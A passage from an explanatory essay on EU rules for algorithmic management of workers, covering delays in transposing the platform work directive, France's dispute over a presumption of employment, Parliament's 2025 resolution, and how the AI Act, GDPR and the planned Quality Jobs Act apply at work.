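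Decisions are even harder to challenge when they are not presented as decisions. Wang (2026), in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work*, describes freelancers who remain on online marketplaces but gradually stop receiving invitations from clients, and asks whether workers and regulators will see harmful decisions clearly enough to contest them. When a platform ranks a freelancer low in search results, it does not close the account or send a letter about the ranking. The recitals help somewhat by extending the right to an explanation to "the lack of a decision or a set of decisions". Article 11 itself does not contain those words, so a court will have to decide how much they add.

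Another criticism was that the law left the business model largely alone. Social Europe's *Platform work directive*, written while governments were still deadlocked, argued that the proposal dealt only tangentially with unpredictable schedules, low pay, lack of transparency, and poor health and safety. The adopted chapter has substantial rules on transparency and safety. The criticism still holds for pay, because a courier can now find out how the app calculates a fare but gains no right under the chapter to a higher one.

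### Transposition by December 2026

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia transposed the directive by the 2 December 2026 deadline, according to an EUobserver count reported in Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status.

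On the day of the deadline, Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's vice-president for social rights, urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) warned in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that states that don't comply risk fines. According to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, unions worried that some countries would use the occasion to weaken existing labour law. Article 26 forbids governments to use the directive as grounds for lowering protection.

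The delay matters to workers because a directive binds governments, and they generally cannot enforce it against a private company until national law implements it. If a platform's software closes a Paris driver's account, the driver must still rely mainly on the GDPR and existing French law. French judges should interpret that law in line with the directive where they can, but they cannot apply Article 10(5) directly to Uber.

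On 11 September, France's labour minister, Jean-Pierre Farandou, told AFP that the government would miss the deadline and would find it difficult to transpose the directive before the presidential term ends in 2027, according to Boursorama's *Travailleurs des plateformes* (2026). Eleven days later, La France insoumise's parliamentary group accused the government of refusing to transpose it, in *Le gouvernement refuse de transposer la directive sur la présomption de salariat* (2026). Left-wing deputies already had their own bill before the Assemblée nationale.

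In February the government asked a mission to prepare options, and it received the mission's report on 2 November. According to Vie publique's *Travailleurs des plateformes*, the report recommends new rights for platform workers and more transparency about the algorithms that match them with customers, with particular attention to drivers and couriers. On algorithms, its recommendations move toward the directive.

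Employment status is again the main dispute. In the opinion piece *Statut des travailleur·euses de plateforme*, Duffour (2026) objects that the mission would keep self-employment as the default and leave workers to seek employee status in the labour courts. By Duffour's account, the mission argues that many workers do not want to be employees, that a presumption of employment would hold back the economy, and that strict rules would encourage evasion. It pointed to Deliveroo's departure from Spain after a presumption was introduced there. Duffour replies that a company's refusal to comply with labour protections is no argument against them, and that workers cannot have the autonomy they want while platforms constantly control them.

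If the mission means that France can do without a presumption, its advice conflicts with Article 5, under which states "shall establish an effective rebuttable legal presumption". Having to go to court does not in itself breach the directive, because the presumption applies in court and administrative proceedings. The French law will have to require the platform to prove that a worker is self-employed once there are signs of direction and control.

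Chaibi does not appear to have commented publicly on the mission's report. The September accusation came from her party's group in the French parliament, not from her. Her own criticism of French policy goes back to the negotiations in Brussels. In February 2024, the magazine Politis quoted her in a headline as saying that Macron was defending the platforms' interests against those of workers.

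## From platform work to AI in every workplace

In recital 8 of her 2020 draft, Chaibi wrote that workers in more and more industries were "managed by and via data, and paid by the job", and that platforms caused insecurity well beyond their own workforce. But the draft applied only to platforms, so a warehouse employee whose handheld scanner records items per hour would have gained no right to know how the employer used the count.

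That employee probably has a minimum wage, paid leave and protection against unfair dismissal, which is much of what Chaibi sought for couriers. Her argument against Uber, that a company with an employer's powers must accept an employer's duties, therefore doesn't show that the warehouse employee needs more. The case for extending the platform rules must be that labour law written for human managers leaves gaps when software does the managing.

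Chaibi supported an extension in 2025, when Parliament took up the subject. The Commission also presents the platform directive as groundbreaking, describing it on its web page *Future of Work in Europe* as establishing "the EU's first algorithmic-transparency duties".

### Algorithmic management outside platforms

Nobody knows exactly how many ordinary employers use algorithmic management. The European Parliament's 2025 resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* puts the share of EU companies that use it between a quarter and 80 per cent. Much of the spread probably comes from differing definitions. High estimates tend to count any software that instructs, monitors or evaluates staff, which can include an ordinary shift planner.

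Firmer figures come from the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, which the resolution cites. It found that 26.5 per cent of workers in the EU had their performance monitored by a computer program and 27.4 per cent received tasks through a computer system. The first figure may be too low, because some people don't know that software is monitoring them.

Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, cite a more recent survey, the October 2026 Eurobarometer, in which 42 per cent of small and medium-sized companies used AI or algorithmic management. Because this figure combines the two, it could include companies that use AI only to write advertisements.

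Aloisi and De Stefano cite a study by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, that associates algorithmic performance monitoring with job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. This suggests that the monitoring harms workers but doesn't prove it, since employers may more closely monitor jobs that were already stressful.

There is better evidence that workers lack information. According to the resolution, fewer than half of workers say their employer told them about its use of digital technologies, while more than half of employers and managers say they did so. Only 18 per cent of workers say they received a detailed explanation. In an OECD survey, 60 per cent of managers thought these tools improved their decisions, but 27 per cent said they could not follow the tools' logic and 28 per cent did not know who would be accountable for a wrong decision.

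### Chaibi and Parliament's 2025 initiative

Andrzej Buła, a Polish member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), wrote the first draft of Parliament's request. The draft, published on 26 June 2025, recommended a directive on systems that monitor, assess or make decisions about workers and the solo self-employed, according to Inside Privacy's *algorithmic management*.

The employment committee debated the draft on 15 July. Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* paraphrases Chaibi's view that it was an excellent basis for legislation. She wanted a new law to draw on the platform directive's principle of human oversight and its definition of the workers covered. She suggested widening that definition to include apprentices, trainees and everyone in the grey area between employee and self-employed. She had been concerned about trainees since her years as an activist.

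Like her, every political group backed some legal framework that day, including the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists, whose speaker wanted workers to be kept constantly informed. The presumption of employment had never had such broad support. Rules on transparency and human oversight are easier to agree on, probably because they don't turn self-employed people into employees or add social contributions to a company's wage bill.

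The agreement did not fully last. On 11 November the committee adopted the report by 41 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, and still asked for a directive, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee maintains its call for directive on AI*. Buła's own political group then led opposition to that request, and members removed it before the final vote, as Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI in the workplace*. The European Parliament adopted the resolution on 17 December by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. The 451 votes in favour were 90 more than a formal request to the Commission needs.

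In the adopted text, Parliament asks for "a proposal", and only after an impact assessment and a test of the effects on competitiveness and small companies. The change had limited legal effect because Parliament also bases its request on the treaty article on working conditions, under which EU rules have to take the form of a directive. In *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, Pape (2026) describes the resolution as a call for a directive. But politically, the change gave the Commission an excuse to offer something weaker. Bertuzzi thought the ambiguity was unlikely to end the Commission's internal deadlock over the issue.

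### What Parliament asked for

Parliament borrowed its definition of algorithmic management from the platform directive and asked for future rules to be consistent with it. Many of Parliament's recommendations adapt platform rules to cover all employers. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, already applies to every workplace but takes a different approach.

| Subject | AI Act | Platform directive | Parliament's request, 2025 |
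|---|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Systems that meet its definition of AI | Automated monitoring and decision-making systems | The same systems as the platform directive |
| Data on emotions | No AI that infers emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons | No processing | No processing |
| Dismissal | Human oversight of the system | A human must decide to close an account | A human must decide |
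| Pay | Human oversight of high-risk systems | Explanation of automated decisions | A human must decide on any change |
| New or updated software | Notice to workers before use of a high-risk system | Consultation on substantial changes | Consultation if pay, tasks, hours or evaluation are directly affected |

Parliament wanted to reserve more decisions for people than the platform directive does. Under its text, a person would have to make every decision to hire or dismiss someone, renew a contract, change pay or impose discipline. A platform can let software set the price of each delivery, but under Parliament's text an employer could not let software cut someone's bonus. The wording is broad enough that it could also require a manager to approve a routine pay rise for length of service.

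Some of the proposed bans on data use are also very broad. The platform directive bans using software to infer a person's health or union membership. Parliament wanted to ban any processing of such data, and of workers' biometric data, without the usual exceptions. Taken literally, this would stop an employer from using fingerprint locks on a laboratory or processing sick notes for sick pay. The Commission would presumably limit the ban to algorithmic management, but Parliament's wording gives employers reason to worry.

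Parliament's recommendations on consultation would help employees more than they first appear to, because every update that directly affects pay, evaluation, working arrangements, tasks or hours would count as a substantial change under the 2002 directive on consultation. Employers could no longer avoid consulting workers by calling a new rating formula a minor technical matter. Workers or their representatives could also demand a review of a whole system if they had good reason to suspect bias or a danger to health. However, Parliament did not ask for the right to bargain over algorithms, which Chaibi had included in her 2020 draft.

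It also left out many of the people she had in mind in July. The final text covers "every worker and employer" and no longer mentions the solo self-employed. It defines a worker by reference to the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, which has treated trainees as workers when they do real work under direction for pay. That definition can also include people who are self-employed only on paper. A genuinely freelance translator working directly for an agency would not be covered, but would have rights to transparency and human oversight when working through a platform.

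### What the AI Act does at work

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI outright and puts requirements on others that it classes as high-risk. Since February 2025 it has banned employers from using AI to infer their staff's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre cannot legally score how cheerful its agents sound, for example. But the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. It does not cover software that looks for signs of frustration in the wording of employees' emails, though the GDPR may still prohibit this.

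High-risk systems include AI used to sort job applications, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or evaluate performance. The companies that develop these systems have most of the duties. They must test and document the systems and design them so that people can oversee them. Employers have fewer duties. The main ones, according to Pape, are informing workers before using a high-risk system and ensuring human oversight. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that significantly affects them, but it doesn't require a human to make the decision.

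This division of duties suits ordinary workplaces in one respect. Large platforms usually build their own software, while a hotel or a small factory buys it, and often gets algorithmic management as one feature of a program bought for another purpose. Such an employer may be unable to explain a rating unless the developer has explained it first.

Even so, the Act leaves out a lot of software. Suppose the warehouse's program counts the items each employee scans and sends a warning to anyone who falls below 100 an hour, a threshold chosen by a manager. The Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so it probably doesn't cover this program, however much pressure the warnings put on employees. The platform directive and Parliament's resolution would both cover it, because they define software by what it does to workers rather than how it works.

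The GDPR does apply to the warehouse, since the scans are personal data. In December 2023 the French data protection authority fined Amazon's French warehouse company over its monitoring of staff through their scanners. But the GDPR regulates the data more than the work, so, as Aloisi and De Stefano point out, a system can comply with data protection rules and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. If the warehouse collects only the data it needs and tells its staff about it, a target of 100 items an hour may be lawful under the GDPR even if nobody can keep up that pace safely. The employee would have to rely on general health and safety law, which requires employers to prevent risks but has no specific rule on algorithms.

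A study for the Commission, published in March 2025, similarly found that existing laws such as the GDPR address some of the risks of algorithmic management but not others, according to Inside Privacy. Pape adds that the GDPR leaves room for argument over when an employer may monitor staff at all.

Employers who say existing law is enough are also relying partly on rules that do not apply yet, and on a privacy law that the Commission wants to relax. The rules on high-risk employment systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital law, moved the date to December 2027. The Commission also proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR, so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

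### The case against another law

Before the December vote, Bitkom, the German digital industry association, argued for rejecting the committee's report. Other employers objected to the wider programme on job quality. BusinessEurope, which represents employers at EU level, warned that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness and that some measures could undermine social dialogue, according to Pape. It also considers job quality in Europe generally good and sees labour and skills shortages as more pressing.

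Employers have some support for this in Parliament's own resolution, which notes that 64 per cent of small and medium-sized companies regard regulatory obstacles or administrative burdens as their biggest problem. A company with thirty employees that buys an AI system to screen applicants already has to comply with the GDPR, the AI Act, equality law and national labour law. A further directive could require it to describe the same system again in a slightly different form. The company might reasonably prefer guidance on existing laws, and it could argue that there is little point in adding to the AI Act before anyone has seen how the Act's employment rules work.

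The objection that a new law would duplicate existing ones is a good reason to draft it carefully, but a weak reason to have no law, because neither the AI Act nor the GDPR contains a general rule that a human must decide on a dismissal. The AI Act will also leave gaps after it takes effect, as the warehouse's simple counting program shows. To limit duplication, a new law could, for instance, accept an AI Act notice as part of the information owed to workers. Parliament itself asked the Commission to avoid overlaps and keep the burden proportionate to a company's size.

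Trade unions drew the opposite conclusion from the December vote. In a statement published by industriAll Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation called for binding legislation and said its members were reporting automated dismissals, invasive surveillance and more intense work. The statement is better evidence of unions' concerns than of how often these things happen.

### The Commission's reply and the Quality Jobs Act

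The Commission had three months to answer Parliament and did so on 10 March 2026. It welcomed the resolution's aims and repeated its general commitment to respond to such requests "with a legislative act", pending consultation of unions and employers. But it did not say what the act would contain or whether it would cover algorithms. Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026) quotes a parliamentary source who called the reply "real doublespeak".

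The letter was clearer about the Commission's preferences. It emphasised enforcing and clarifying existing protections, with "targeted complementary measures" where necessary, and said any EU action must not duplicate the AI Act or the GDPR. It also acknowledged that those laws cover algorithmic management only in part, since the GDPR applies where an employer processes personal data and the AI Act where a system counts as AI. That leaves room for a law to fill the gaps, though perhaps a much shorter one than Parliament described.

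EU rules on algorithmic management in every workplace would probably come through the Quality Jobs Act, which von der Leyen announced in September 2025. EU law requires the Commission to consult unions and employers twice before it proposes legislation on working conditions. The first consultation opened on 4 December 2025, two weeks before Parliament's vote, and drew responses from 12 trade union and 22 employer organisations. The second ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management as one of five priorities, with the aims of making automated decisions more transparent and "human-centred" and protecting employees from excessive monitoring.

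Aloisi and De Stefano wrote on 30 November that Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner in charge, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal, with a chapter on algorithmic management, in early December 2026. The proposal would then have to be negotiated, which took more than two years for platform work.

Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to include risk assessments, bans on intrusive surveillance and a right to independent human review. They would also keep employers responsible for software they buy from others, so that a manager could not blame the vendor for an unfair rating. They go further than Parliament on collective rights, arguing that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before the employer installs it, and that collective bargaining should cover both its introduction and its design. In response to concerns that this would hold back innovation, they cite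 an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains. Three firms are too few to settle the matter, and consultation gives workers less power than bargaining. The bargaining right they propose is close to the one in Article 5 of Chaibi's 2020 draft, extended from couriers and drivers to everyone with an employer.
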